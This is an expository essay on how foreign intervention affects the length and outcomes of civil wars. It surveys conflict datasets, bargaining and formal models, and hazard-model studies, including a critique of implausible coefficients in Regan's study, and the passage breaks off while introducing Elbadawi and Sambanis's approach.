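# Outside intervention in civil wars and its effect on how long they last and how they end

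## Civil wars, outside support and why fighting goes on

A civil war is an armed conflict within one state between its government and one or more organised groups that want to replace the government or change the status of a territory. Foreign states take part in most civil wars. They send troops, weapons or money, train recruits, share intelligence, or let fighters shelter on their side of the border, and in many wars rival foreign states support opposing sides at the same time. Political scientists study the effect of intervention on how long the fighting lasts and how it ends, and whether the prospect of intervention changes what governments and rebels demand.

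### Counting civil wars and timing their end

Much of the evidence comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group at Uppsala University in Sweden whose data go back to 1946. UCDP counts a dispute over government or territory as a conflict if at least one side is a government and the fighting causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. It classifies the conflict as a war in any year with at least 1,000 such deaths. For 2025, *UCDP* (2026) reported 65 conflicts involving at least one state, 13 of which were wars.

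The choice of threshold also affects how long wars seem to last. If fighting kills 1,500 people in its first year and 600 in each of the next four, the upper threshold counts it as a one-year war. The lower one counts it as a five-year conflict that may still be going on. A rebellion that goes quiet drops out of the lists and can reappear later, so many researchers count episodes (unbroken runs of active conflict) rather than whole rebellions.

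A civil war can end in a government victory, a rebel victory or a settlement between the two sides. Foreign help can change how long a war lasts without changing how it ends, or the reverse. For example, air strikes could let a government crush a rebellion in six months, or let rebels take the capital in the same time. The two wars would be equally long but have opposite results.

Researchers usually measure duration through the hazard, the chance that a war ends in a given month or year if it has lasted until then. If 100 wars are running in January and 10 of them end by December, the hazard for that year is 10 percent. At a steady 10 percent a year, wars last about ten years on average, and at 5 percent about twenty. To study outcomes, researchers split the hazard by type of ending, a method called competing-risks analysis. The ten wars might include five government victories, two rebel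 victories and three settlements. This method can detect effects that don't show up in the overall hazard. If outside support makes rebel victory more likely and settlement less likely by equal amounts, the total stays at 10 percent.

Since 1945, civil wars have started more often than they have ended. Fearon (2017), in *Civil War & the Current International System*, counted about 2.2 new civil wars a year and 1.77 endings. The difference of 0.43 a year adds up to about thirty wars over seven decades, close to the number he found in progress in the years before 2014. The wars still in progress in 2014 had lasted more than twenty years on average, with a median of fourteen. These durations overstate the length of a typical civil war, because a count taken at one time is more likely to include a long war than a short one.

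### What counts as support

Meier (2022), in *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook*, defines external support as militarily relevant assistance that an outside party gives to a warring party with the intent to help it in that conflict. The codebook has ten categories:

- troops
- use of the supporter's military infrastructure, or joint operations
- weapons
- other equipment and logistics
- training and expertise
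- funding
- intelligence
- access to territory, which includes sanctuary for fighters
- other material help
- help of unknown type

Uppsala's coders count both foreign states and armed groups as supporters, but most research on intervention concerns states. The terms "intervener" and "backer" here mean a state or a group of states.

The intent requirement in Uppsala's definition excludes humanitarian aid, diplomatic backing, offers to mediate and sanctions against the other side, as well as help that nobody meant to give. When the Gaddafi regime in Libya collapsed in 2011, arms and fighters flowed into northern Mali, and Fearon treats that flow as one cause of the war there. Uppsala's definition would not count it as external support, because no government set out to arm the Malian rebels.

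The coders did not count ordinary commercial arms sales between states as outside support, but they counted any weapons sale to a rebel group. A government that buys jets at market price therefore appears to have no foreign backing, while rebels who buy rifles from a neighbouring state appear to have it. Syria was particularly hard to code. The coders left American support for the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces out of the conflict between that group and the Syrian government, because Washington's declared target was the Islamic State. They coded Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, as part of the Syrian government's own forces.

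One-sided, or biased, intervention supports only the government or only the rebels. In a two-sided intervention, different outside states support the government and the rebels at the same time. Scholars also call this balanced or competitive intervention, and it includes much of what newspapers call proxy war. In Angola, the Soviet Union and Cuba backed the governing MPLA, while the United States and South Africa backed the UNITA rebels. (Uppsala's variable for support to "both sides" records a rarer case, in which a single supporter helps both parties in the same year, often because it changed sides.) Neutral intervention, such as mediation or impartial peacekeeping, aims to favour neither side. Peacekeeping is not always neutral in practice. Fearon lists Cambodia, Bosnia, Sierra Leone and Mali among the places where it began as, or turned into, military operations against rebels.

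### How common foreign backing is

Foreign states intervened in 145 of the 187 civil war episodes (78 percent) between 1975 and 2017, according to Han and Keskin (2025), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention*, a working paper that draws on the Uppsala external support data. Both the government and the rebels had foreign help in 66 episodes, only one side had it in 79, and neither side did in 42. Han and Keskin found more than one supporter per side in 59 of the 66 episodes with help on both sides. The count of 66 may be somewhat too high for episodes in which both sides had help at the same time, because counting by episode does not show whether they had it in the same years.

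Many scholars believe outside support makes wars longer, but comparing the 145 episodes with the 42 does not by itself show its effect. Interveners choose which wars to enter, and if they tend to join wars that were already hard to end, wars with support would last longer even if the support had no effect. A long war also gives foreign states more time to join. Researchers call this distortion selection, and it affects nearly every comparison of wars with and without intervention.

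*External support in armed conflicts* (Meier, Karlén and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset, reports a dramatic rise in the number of supporters, a growing share of interventions on the government's side, and a shift towards direct military intervention as the main form of help. Some of this may come from how the coders treat coalitions. They enter each member state separately, and where a coalition has a joint mandate and one member fights, they record every member that deploys troops as giving troop support, including those that only fly supplies. According to the codebook, this inflates the number of supporters in years with large coalitions.

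The external support figures stop at 2017. For 2025, Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts, the most since the records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, and WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* describes the other 57 as fights between governments and rebels within a country. Thirteen of the 65 were wars, the most since 1992, including the one between Russia and Ukraine. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, classifies conflicts slightly differently and counts six between states in 2025.

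Uppsala University classes a civil conflict as internationalised when a foreign state sends troops to fight in it. It gave no separate figure for these conflicts when it announced its 2025 totals. Siri Aas Rustad, who led the companion report by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), referred to "more internationalized conflicts" but also gave no figure. Any such figure would be smaller than the number of foreign-backed wars, because it would leave out those in which the backers send only money, weapons or advisers.

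### Why a deal should be possible

Fighting destroys things that both sides want. The bargaining model of war is an attempt to explain why they fight anyway instead of agreeing on the likely result. Han and Keskin and much of the literature on intervention build on this model.

Suppose a government and a rebel movement are contesting a stake worth 1, such as control of the state with its revenue and offices. If they fight to the end, the rebels have a 0.2 probability of winning everything and the government has a 0.8 probability. Each side also loses the equivalent of 0.08 of the stake in lives, money and ruined property. The expected value of war is therefore 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12 for the rebels and 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72 for the government.

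The rebels prefer any deal that gives them more than 0.12 to war. The government prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.72, and so gives the rebels less than 0.28. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives the rebels between 0.12 and 0.28, and this interval is called the bargaining range. If the rebels win with probability *p*, and war costs the rebels *c* and the government *k*, the range runs from *p* − *c* to *p* + *k*. Its width is *c* + *k*, here 0.16, because a deal saves both sides the costs of war.

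In a real settlement, a share of 0.2 might mean some ministries and army commands, or self-government for one region. The example assumes that the stake divides smoothly, that each side acts as one decision-maker and that both know all the numbers. Even so, it shows that strength alone does not explain why rebels fight, contrary to a common intuition. Rebels with a 0.6 chance of winning would face a range from 0.52 to 0.68, so they should still reach a deal, on better terms than weak rebels would get. A backer that only makes one side stronger moves the range without closing it, so something else must explain why foreign-backed wars go on.

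### Why the fighting goes on anyway

Private information is part of the reason fighting goes on. Suppose the government does not know whether it faces weak rebels, with a 0.2 chance of winning, or strong ones, with a 0.4 chance because they have hidden stocks of arms. Weak rebels will accept a share of 0.12, while strong rebels will hold out for 0.32. If the government offers 0.32, it gets peace for certain and keeps 0.68. If it offers 0.12, weak rebels accept and it keeps 0.88, but strong rebels fight and it can expect only 0.52, which is its 0.6 chance of winning minus the 0.08 it loses by fighting.

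If the government thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the rebels are strong, the low offer is worth two-thirds of 0.88 plus one-third of 0.52, or 0.76. That is more than the 0.68 it would get from the safe offer, so it makes the low offer, and one time in three there is a war. This happens even though nobody has miscalculated and there was a deal that both sides preferred to fighting. The low offer is the better choice for the government as long as it thinks the chance of strong rebels is below about 56 percent.

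Strong rebels cannot convince the government of their strength by announcing it, since weak rebels would say the same, and revealing where their arms are would help the government destroy them. Battles are harder to fake, so the two sides' estimates of each other's strength should move closer together as they fight. Hidden information therefore explains the first years of a war better than the twentieth. Foreign support can slow this learning. Han and Keskin point out that extra patrons add doubt about how much fighting capacity new resources will produce. Each side also has to guess how long the other's patrons will keep supporting it.

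A commitment problem, in which one side cannot be trusted to keep a deal once power shifts, does not fade in this way. Suppose both sides know all the numbers and agree to give the rebels 0.2. Two countries that make peace can both keep their armies, but peace inside a state usually means that the rebels hand in their weapons or put them under the government's command. Their chance of winning a new war then falls, say to 0.02. The government could now return to war and expect 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90, so it has no reason to leave the rebels more than 0.10, whatever it signed. The rebels can foresee this, and 0.10 is less than the 0.12 they expect from fighting on. They therefore keep their weapons and the war continues, although both sides would have preferred the 0.2 deal if it had held.

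The deal breaks down because disarmament lowers the rebels' chances by 0.18, more than the 0.16 that the two sides together would lose by fighting. If disarming cut the rebels' chances only from 0.2 to 0.1, the government would still leave them up to 0.18, and a smaller settlement could survive. It could also survive if an outsider made the government lose enough by breaking its word. These figures leave out anything the rebels could secure before disarming, which is substantial in some wars.

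Fearon argues that this problem is most severe in wars over the central government, where whoever controls the army and the capital can crush the other side. Both sides can have this fear. In his reading of the Syrian war, Assad and his supporters believed that sharing control of the army would expose them to genocide, and even moderate opposition leaders could not promise that more extreme factions would stay out of power. The opposition could not accept a deal that gave it no real control of the army, because nothing would then stop Assad from using the army against it in revenge. Wars over regional autonomy are somewhat easier to settle, since a regional government can keep its own institutions, though the central government may fear that the region will use them to demand more.

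The record roughly fits this account. Fearon finds that a large majority of the civil wars over central government since 1945, and about half of those over autonomy, ended in military victory rather than a significant negotiated sharing of power. Victory is also hard to achieve. Some of the strongest armies in the world have struggled against guerrillas. The armies of poor states, with less money and weaker command, do worse and kill more civilians, which can bring the rebels new recruits. A rebel group that has grown large enough to survive may therefore face a government that can neither defeat it nor offer it a promise worth having. Fearon lists the conflicts in Afghanistan, Myanmar, the Philippines, India, Turkey and Somalia among the very long ones still in progress in 2014.

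## Formal models of how support changes a war already under way

Once a war has started, each side keeps choosing between fighting on and settling, and outside support changes how attractive each choice is. Patrick Regan, a political scientist who compiled monthly data on interventions in civil wars since 1945, treated this as a comparison of expected values. A side that fights on wins with probability *P* and loses with probability 1 − *P*. If U_win, U_lose and U_negotiate are the values it puts on winning, losing and settling, it fights on as long as

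*P* > (U_negotiate − U_lose) / (U_win − U_lose)

In the earlier bargaining example, the stake is worth 1, fighting costs each side 0.08 and a deal would give the rebels 0.2. Winning is worth 0.92 to the rebels and losing is worth −0.08, so they do better by fighting only if their chance of winning is above 0.28. With a 0.2 chance they accept the deal, but if a backer raises their chance to 0.35, they reject it and fight on.

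Regan's rule treats the government's offer as fixed, but a government facing stronger rebels would rather offer them up to 0.43 than fight, so it could improve its terms. Help that pays for the fighting does more damage to the chances of a deal. If backers covered all the costs on both sides, the bargaining range of 0.12 to 0.28 would shrink to a single point at 0.2, and slight overconfidence on either side would be enough to prevent a deal. The rule also leaves out time, so it cannot show how long a war will last.

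### Victory, defeat and stalemate, period by period

In *Civil war termination*, Fearon and Laitin (2008) divide a war into periods. In each period of fighting, the government wins outright with probability p_G and the rebels with probability p_R. Otherwise the war continues in stalemate. They mainly have in mind victories caused by a change in foreign backing, such as an outside state giving the government decisive help or abandoning the rebels. A collapse in one side's will to fight, or luck on the battlefield, could also bring victory.

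In each period, an ongoing war ends with probability p_G + p_R, so its expected duration is 1/(p_G + p_R) periods. The government's chance of eventually winning is p_G/(p_G + p_R). The values below are illustrations, not estimates from real wars.

| Support | p_G | p_R | Expected length in periods | Government wins in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6.7 | 67% |
| Two-sided, blocking both victories | 0.03 | 0.03 | 16.7 | 50% |
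| Strong, government only | 0.30 | 0.02 | 3.1 | 94% |
| Moderate, rebels only | 0.04 | 0.06 | 10.0 | 40% |

In this model, support for both sides lengthens the war because each backer prevents the other side from winning. Support for one side can shorten or lengthen it. Strong help to the government halves the length of the war, while moderate help to the rebels makes them as strong as a previously stronger opponent and lengthens it. Overwhelming help to the rebels would shorten the war again.

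Two wars can have the same p_G and p_R, and so the same expected length, even if one has foreign backers on both sides and the other has none. Fearon and Laitin conclude that the start or end of foreign support should predict the end of a war better than the presence of support does. They looked for such changes in 30 randomly chosen case narratives.

Fearon and Laitin hold p_G and p_R constant, whatever happens on the battlefield. In a real war, a backer may withdraw because its side is already losing, so the withdrawal would coincide with the end of the war without fully causing it. They raise this problem themselves.

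### Power-sharing as a gamble

The same model gives a reason why the two sides do not settle while they wait for a victory. Controlling the state is worth π in each period, and each side loses *c* in each period of fighting. A side that loses the war receives −*d* in every later period, which stands for death, prison or persecution. Both sides discount a payoff one period away to a fraction δ of its value today.

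In Fearon and Laitin's model, the government can offer the rebels a share of power, but any such arrangement breaks down at once and one side seizes everything. If the rebels accepted 30 percent of the offices, for example, they would have a 30 percent chance of taking total control. The winner can then eliminate the loser for good at a cost *k*.

A winner has good reason to destroy a defeated rebel group, even at some loss to itself, because rebels who prefer fighting to getting nothing will go back to war if they survive. Fearon and Laitin see this as prudence that does not require hatred. The war continues only if none of three promises can be believed, since any one of them would make a deal possible: the parties' promise not to seize full control, the winner's promise to spare the loser, and the loser's promise to stay peaceful.

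Both sides prefer the power-sharing gamble to war if

2*c* ≥ *pd* + *k*(1 − *p*δ)

In this condition, *p* is the chance of stalemate, 1 − p_G − p_R, not the rebels' chance of winning as in the bargaining example. The left side is what the government and rebels together save by not fighting for one period. On the right, *pd* is the punishment that another period of stalemate would have postponed, and the second term is the cost of eliminating the loser, spread over time. The prize π does not appear because someone holds it whether or not they fight.

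Let π = 10, *d* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. In a costly war with *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.85, the left side of the inequality is 2 and the right side is 0.97, so both sides prefer to gamble on power-sharing. With *c* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.94, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 1.02, so they fight on. In this second war, the two sides' combined expected value is 90.9 from fighting and 89.5 from the gamble. Fighting is worth slightly more because, although war is costly, neither side faces elimination while it lasts.

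The chances of stalemate in these two cases match the first two rows of the table, but the lower cost of fighting prevents the deal. With *c* = 1, the condition would still hold at *p* = 0.94, and with *c* = 0.4, it would fail even at *p* = 0.85. Foreign money that lowers a side's cost of fighting can therefore prevent a settlement even if it doesn't change the military balance.

Strong support for the government can also remove the rebels' reason to fight. Fearon and Laitin call a rebel group viable if it prefers fighting to getting nothing, which requires p_Rπ − p_G*d* > *c*(1 − δ). With *c* = 1, the right side is 0.1. The left side is 0.4 for the rebels in the first row of the table, so they are viable. It is −0.1 for those in the third row, who face a strongly supported government and would do better to give up.

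The all-or-nothing result comes from the assumption that power-sharing fails immediately, which Fearon and Laitin describe as stark. By their count, 9 of the 70 finished wars over central government ended in power-sharing. At least three of those arrangements, in Cambodia, Laos and Zimbabwe, later gave way to control by one side. Power-sharing seems rare and fragile, but it does not always collapse, let alone immediately.

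Stable power-sharing is possible in the model if *k* is so high that the winner would not try to eliminate the loser. It might be that high when rebels have good terrain or strong local support. A refuge across the border could have the same effect, so outside support might sometimes make a settlement easier to keep. Fearon and Laitin also sketch a version in which the government learns how hard the rebels are to eliminate only by fighting them, which would explain wars that end in a compromise after years of combat.

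### A backer that chooses its side

Robert Powell, another political scientist, started from a war of attrition, a contest in which two sides keep taking losses until one gives up and the other takes the prize. Neither side knows how much the other can bear. Powell added the outside state as a third player that can choose to take a side.

The third party in this model cares who wins and, if it takes a side, also wants to have backed the winner. It receives a steady gain or loss while the fighting continues. A neighbouring state, for example, might profit from smuggled minerals or bear the burden of sheltering refugees. An outsider that profits from the war has less reason to end it quickly.

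Powell found what he calls a boomerang effect, which makes alignments hard to predict and coalitions unstable. To illustrate, suppose an outside state thinks the rebels are equally likely to be determined or wavering, and it joins the government. Four in five wavering groups would then give up, while a determined group would fight on. If the rebels are still fighting a month later, the chance that they are determined has risen from 50 to 83 percent. The outside state now has a reason to doubt its choice, and perhaps to change sides.

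This depends on the rebels' determination being hidden and on the outsider wanting to end up on the winning side. If everyone knew how determined the rebels were, the outsider would learn nothing new from their survival.

Powell's assumption also conflicts with a remark by Fearon and Laitin, who doubt that many backers join a side that is about to win anyway, since they would gain nothing by it. But a state might back such a side to gain influence over the next government. If many states do, the supported side in wars with one-sided support will win more often than the support itself can explain.

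### Rival backers and the price of arms

*A theory of competing interventions by external powers in intrastate conflicts* (Chang and Sellak, 2022) models two competing backers that first decide, at the same time, how much military aid to give. The government then buys arms, and the rebels buy theirs after seeing the government's choice. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, so a government with 30 units against the rebels' 10 wins with probability 0.75.

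Aid makes arms cheaper. A unit of arms costs 1 without aid and 1/(1 + *M*)^θ with aid of *M*, where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how effective the aid is. If θ is 0.5, aid of 3 cuts the price to a half, and aid of 15 cuts it to a quarter.

Because the government moves first, it can sometimes buy so many arms that the rebels do best to buy none. Chang and Sellak call this outcome armed peace. It happens if

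*S*₁ ≥ (2*V*₂/*V*₁)^(1/θ) × *S*₂

Here *S*₁ is the value the government's backer puts on a government victory, and *S*₂ is the value the rebels' backer puts on a rebel victory. *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values the government and the rebels put on holding power. If the two sides value power equally and θ is 0.5, the government's backer must care four times as much as its rival to prevent the war. If aid is less effective and θ is 0.25, it must care sixteen times as much. With θ at 0.5, a backer that cares twice as much raises the government's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.71 but does not prevent the war.

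If the two backers value victory equally, their aid does not change either side's chance of winning. Suppose each side values power at 40, each backer values its side's victory at 16, and θ is 0.5. Without aid, each side buys 10 units of arms. With aid, each backer spends 3, the price of arms halves, and each side buys 20 units for the same outlay. Each side's chance of winning stays at 0.5, while each backer's expected payoff falls from 8 to 5. But neither backer would gain by stopping alone. If the government's backer stopped, the government's chance of winning would drop to 0.25 and the backer's payoff to 4. If the rebels' backer stopped, the rebels would buy no arms and the backer's payoff would be zero.

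If only the government has a backer, and that backer cares enough, the result is armed peace. If only the rebels have one, there is always fighting. The second result depends on Chang and Sellak's simplifying assumption that the government values power less than twice as much as the rebels do (*V*₁ < 2*V*₂). Under this assumption, the rebels would fight even if neither side had a backer. A government that valued power more than twice as much as the rebels did could deter them without help, and foreign aid to the rebels could then cause a war.

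Chang and Sellak's game has one round of arming and one contest, so it can show when rebels take up arms but cannot distinguish a two-year war from a twenty-year one. They nevertheless describe its fighting outcomes as prolonged or never-ending wars. They also give each side one backer, although most of the two-sided wars that Han and Keskin counted had several backers on a side. Their model leaves out the risk that rival backers end up fighting each other. In the doctoral thesis *Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars*, Noel Anderson argues that this risk often makes backers care more about not losing than about winning.

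### Support that drives groups apart

Outside support may also change how the two sides see each other. *External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War* (Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth, 2020) models how intervention interacts with ethnic polarisation, the division of a society into a few large groups that are socially or ideologically far apart. The model covers how a rebellion starts and escalates into war. It does not cover how long the war lasts, but the process it describes could continue once a war is under way.

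In the basic version, one ethnic group controls the government and another lives in a region that might secede. The two groups compete over income, such as revenue from natural resources. Members of the regional group also suffer an alienation cost from living under the other group's rule, which grows with the distance between the groups. A foreign sponsor may promise the region economic aid if it secedes. If the region rebels, both sides arm, the government proposes how to divide the income, and the rebels accept or go to war.

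A settlement is certain if the combined cost of war to both sides is at least as large as

the rebels' chance of winning × (promised aid + alienation cost)

Secession would give the rebels the sponsor's aid and an end to rule by the other group, and no division of income within the existing state can provide either. If these gains are large enough, no settlement is better than war for both sides. Sambanis and colleagues point out that war is then possible without hidden information or a commitment problem, the two usual explanations.

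Suppose the income is 100, war would cost each side 8, the alienation cost is 15 and arms cost the rebels twice as much as the government. With no promise of aid, the rebels would win with probability 0.37. Their expected extra gain from secession is 5.5, less than the combined war cost of 16, so the two sides settle. A promise of 30 in aid raises the expected gain to 18.9, which makes war possible. It also raises the rebels' chance of winning to 0.42, because they arm more heavily for a larger prize. Other models examine how the parties' demands change when they merely expect outside help.

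Sambanis and colleagues then let the distance between the groups grow with total arming. When people see both sides preparing for war along ethnic lines, they identify more strongly with their ethnic group, which raises the alienation cost and makes war more likely. Cheaper arms for either side start this process, even when a sponsor arms the government to prevent a war.

How much this matters depends on the balance of power. If, in the same example, each unit of arms on either side adds 0.06 to the alienation cost, the rebels' expected extra gain rises to about 20. If a sponsor then halves the government's cost of arming, total arming goes up by about a quarter and alienation rises with it. But the rebels' chance of winning drops to 0.27 and their expected gain to about 13, so there is a settlement after all. Aid to the government would backfire if the rebels were already more likely to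 win and alienation responded strongly to arming.

The evidence for the model is thin. In an online supplement, Sambanis and colleagues show that the known correlation between ethnic polarisation and civil war holds only during the Cold War, when rival interventions were common. But the Cold War differed from later decades in many other ways, so the pattern is consistent with the model but doesn't show that the model's mechanism caused it.

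They also apply the model to Ukraine. In their account, governments in Kyiv before 2013 balanced between Russia and the West, and between the country's western and eastern regions. Competing offers from the European Union and Russia made that balance harder to keep. A trade agreement with the Union appealed to one part of the country but threatened the Russian trade that industry in the south and east depended on. The case shows how the process could work, but a single case chosen as an illustration cannot test the model.

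### Where the models disagree

The models differ most on support for the government alone. In Fearon and Laitin's model, such support shortens the war if it makes a government victory much more likely, and it may leave the rebels with no reason to fight. Chang and Sellak find that it prevents fighting only if the backer cares enough. Sambanis and colleagues find that it can deter rebels but can also drive the groups further apart. Choosing between these models would take evidence on how rebels and their supporters react when the government gets more arms.

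The models also disagree about what foreign money does. In Fearon and Laitin's condition for power-sharing, anything that makes fighting cheaper makes settlement harder. In Chang and Sellak's model, equal aid to both sides leaves their own spending unchanged, because they use the lower price to buy more arms. In the model by Sambanis and colleagues, a subsidy that covers part of a side's military spending does not change how much it arms, as long as the subsidy is smaller than what that side would have spent anyway. Aid that lowers the cost of each additional unit leads it to arm more. The same amount of foreign money could therefore make a war cheaper for those fighting it or make it bigger, depending on how the backer delivers it.

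Testing the models also requires different comparisons between real wars. Chang and Sellak's results depend on how much the backers care and how much aid they give, so comparing wars with different levels of support could help test them. Fearon and Laitin's results depend on backers arriving or leaving, which researchers would miss if they recorded only whether a war had foreign support. If Powell is right that outsiders choose sides partly by who looks likely to win, this selection distorts both comparisons, because support partly reflects each side's existing chances.

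## Statistical studies of whether outside support lengthens civil wars

In the formal models, foreign help can lengthen or shorten a war, depending on who gets it and how much. Around 2000, several groups of researchers tried to measure which effect prevails in real wars. Most found that wars with outside support last longer, but one team found that military intervention on the rebels' side shortens wars. The study that others treated as the standard has coefficients in its main table that are far too large to believe.

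### How a hazard model works

A hazard model estimates how the hazard, here the monthly chance of an ending, differs between wars. In its most common form,

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β*x*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard, the chance that a war without foreign support ends in its *t*-th month, and *x* is 1 in a month with support and 0 in a month without it. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which support multiplies the chance of an ending. If the baseline is 2 percent a month and β is −0.69, the hazard ratio is 0.5, and a war with support has a 1 percent chance of ending each month. If these rates stayed constant, a war would last 50 months on average without support and 100 months with it. Researchers add a term for every other trait that might matter, such as income or terrain, and estimate the coefficients that make the recorded endings most likely.

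Some versions of the model estimate the length of the war directly. In these, a coefficient of 0.69 means that the war lasts twice as long, so two studies can both find that outside support lengthens wars but report coefficients with opposite signs.

A hazard model can include wars that have not ended, because it uses the fact that they lasted through every month up to the end of the data. The economists Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2001), in *On the Duration of Civil War*, an early draft of a later article, show why this matters. In their data, wars that began before 1980 lasted 78 months on average and wars that began in the 1980s lasted 105. But a fifth of the 1980s wars were still going on when the data stopped at the end of 1999, so the true average for that decade must be higher.

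Hazard models also let support begin in the middle of a war. Comparing the average lengths of wars with and without support ignores this timing, and can make support seem to lengthen wars when it has no effect. Suppose every war has a 2 percent chance of ending each month, with or without support, and every war without a backer has a 2 percent chance of gaining one each month. Wars that gain a backer will last about 75 months on average, and wars that end without one will last about 25, because a war has to survive long enough for a backer to join. A hazard model avoids this error by counting the months before the backer arrives as months without support.

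### Regan's 150 conflicts

Regan (2002), in *Third-party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts*, treated outside intervention as a form of conflict management, which should shorten wars. He also expected its effect to depend on which side received help and when. According to a literature review by Potter and Scott (2010), *Issues in third-party intervention research and the role of destruction in conflict*, he predicted that early help to the government would shorten a conflict and early help to the rebels would lengthen it.

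Patrick Regan's data cover 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999, of which 101 had outside interventions. He recorded 1,036 separate interventions, about ten for each conflict that had any. Of these, 608 supported governments, 378 supported rebels and 50 were neutral. The conflicts lasted 13,048 months in total, an average of just over seven years each.

By month 48, 60 percent of Regan's conflicts with interventions were still going on, compared with 37 percent of those without. If each group's monthly chance of ending were constant, these shares would imply average lengths of about eight years and four years. But if the shares come from sorting conflicts by whether they ever had an intervention, they exaggerate the effect. In the made-up example where support does nothing, 62 percent of the wars with a backer and 15 percent of those without one reach month 48, a wider gap than Regan's. His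 argument therefore depends on the hazard model, which he estimated month by month.

Regan concluded that outside interventions tend to lengthen conflicts. Potter and Scott report that the effect was large once he separated military from economic help, and that neutral interventions were also associated with longer conflicts. They also report that Paul Collier and Nicholas Sambanis called his work the gold standard in the field but complained that he had left out important variables, which they did not specify.

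### Coefficients near 11

In the manuscript of Regan's article, some intervention coefficients in the first results table are slightly above 11. The model describes the length of the conflict, so a coefficient of that size multiplies the expected duration by about 80,000, which would extend a four-year war to about 320,000 years.

The way the data record interventions could explain these numbers. Suppose a backer starts sending weapons in the tenth month of a war and continues until the war ends in month 60. If the data record the intervention only in the month it begins, month 10 counts as a month with support and every other month, including the last, counts as a month without it. The model then compares the months in which interventions start with all other months. Backers seldom start helping a side in the month the war ends, so almost no wars would end in the months recorded as having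 support, whatever effect the support had later.

Regan's totals can be used to check whether this could produce a coefficient above 11. At most 150 conflicts ended in 13,048 months, so the average chance of an ending was about 1.15 percent a month. If all 1,036 interventions began in different months, and those months were like any others, about 12 wars should have ended in them. If only one had, the estimated duration in a model with a constant hazard and no other variables would be about 12 times as long with intervention. That is a coefficient of about 2.5, which is very large but far below 11.

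A coefficient above 11 requires that there were no endings at all in the months concerned, not just almost none. The computer can then always improve the fit a little by raising the coefficient, and it reports whatever value it had reached when it stopped. The 80,000 therefore shows only that there were no endings in those months.

Finding no wars that ended in the month an intervention began is more surprising for common kinds of intervention than for rare ones. For the 50 neutral interventions, fewer than one such ending would be expected by chance, so finding none would be unremarkable. For all 1,036 interventions together, finding none by luck would be very unlikely. That result would show that states rarely start to intervene in the last month of a war, but it would be little evidence of whether their help makes the war longer.

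The second model in the same table fits this explanation less neatly. Its coefficients on military support are of ordinary size, −0.01 for help to governments and 0.53 for help to rebels. If marking only the first month had removed the endings for every kind of help, both should also be enormous. Either some wars did end in the months when such support began, or another intervention variable in the model already accounts for the missing endings. The coding explains how a coefficient could reach 11, but it may not be the full explanation.

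Recording support in every month it lasts would remove the problem, but that requires an end date for each support programme, and secret arms deliveries often have no clear one.

### Which side the help went to

The effect of one-sided help is unclear from the published abstract. According to one sentence, bias towards either side is the only feature of an intervention that "reduces the likelihood that a conflict will end in the next month". Taken literally, this means that one-sided help lengthens wars. According to the next sentence, neutral interventions are less effective than biased ones, which implies that one-sided help shortens wars if "effective" means shortening the war. One of the two sentences seems to contain a mistake.

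In the manuscript's table, the coefficient for military help to the government is −0.01, which means that such help made a conflict about 1 percent shorter. The coefficient for military help to the rebels is 0.53, which means that it made a conflict about 70 percent longer. Neither coefficient is statistically significant, although the claims in the manuscript's text about support for one side are stronger.

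The table does not settle whether help to rebels lengthens wars, because a statistically insignificant estimate does not show that there is no effect. The estimated 70 percent increase would matter a great deal if it were real. If that estimate fails the usual 5 percent test, its 95 percent confidence interval includes no change in length, but also extends to wars at least 2.9 times as long. For help to governments, the best single estimate is that it made no difference, though that estimate is also uncertain.

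Later scholars have summarised Regan's article differently. Potter and Scott report that early help to the government had no significant effect and that help to the rebels lengthened conflicts slightly. Christopher Linebarger and Andrew Enterline, in a chapter of *What Do We Know about Civil Wars* (Mason and Mitchell, 2016), report that one-sided interventions had no effect. Citations of Regan for the claim that outside support lengthens wars should specify the kind of support, because the evidence that one-sided military help does so is much weaker than his general conclusion suggests.

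### Support for both sides, 1820 to 1992

In *Killing Time* (2000), Dylan Balch-Lindsay and Andrew Enterline pointed out that outside states can gain from a longer war, though policymakers often praise third parties for their power to stop the killing. A state might want to exhaust a rival that is paying for the other side, or to keep taking minerals from territory that its allies hold. If interveners have such aims, a finding that intervention lengthens wars would not mean that they had failed.

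A 2000 article co-written by Enterline covers civil wars from 1820 to 1992 and separates support for the government, support for the rebels and support for both sides. Enterline's later chapter with Linebarger, in Mason and Mitchell, reports that support for both sides makes a negotiated settlement less likely and prolongs the fighting, a finding it credits to the 2000 article and a 2008 follow-up that Enterline also co-wrote. Support for the government alone was associated with an earlier settlement, and support for the rebels alone with a better chance of rebel victory.

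These results fit Fearon and Laitin's model, in which backers on both sides prevent either side from winning. They also show why a single variable for "intervention" can mislead. Suppose two-sided support doubles the length of a war while support for the government alone cuts it by a third. A study that combines the two will report an average that depends on how many wars of each type it includes. If a third of the wars with intervention had support on both sides, the average war with intervention would be about 11 percent longer than one without, even though neither kind of support has an effect close to that.

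A list of civil wars that starts in 1820 has many more wars than one that starts in 1945 or 1960, which makes it easier to detect the effects of rarer kinds of support. But the model then assumes that support had the same effect in the 1830s as in the 1980s, when a backer could fly in anti-aircraft missiles.

### Predicted intervention instead of actual intervention

A long war may attract interveners, so even a well-built hazard model can fail to separate cause from effect. Elbadawi and Sambanis tried to avoid this problem in their 2000 World Bank working paper, *External interventions and the duration of civil wars*, by replacing actual intervention with expected intervention. They predicted that help to rebels would lengthen wars by sustaining groups otherwise too weak to keep fighting.

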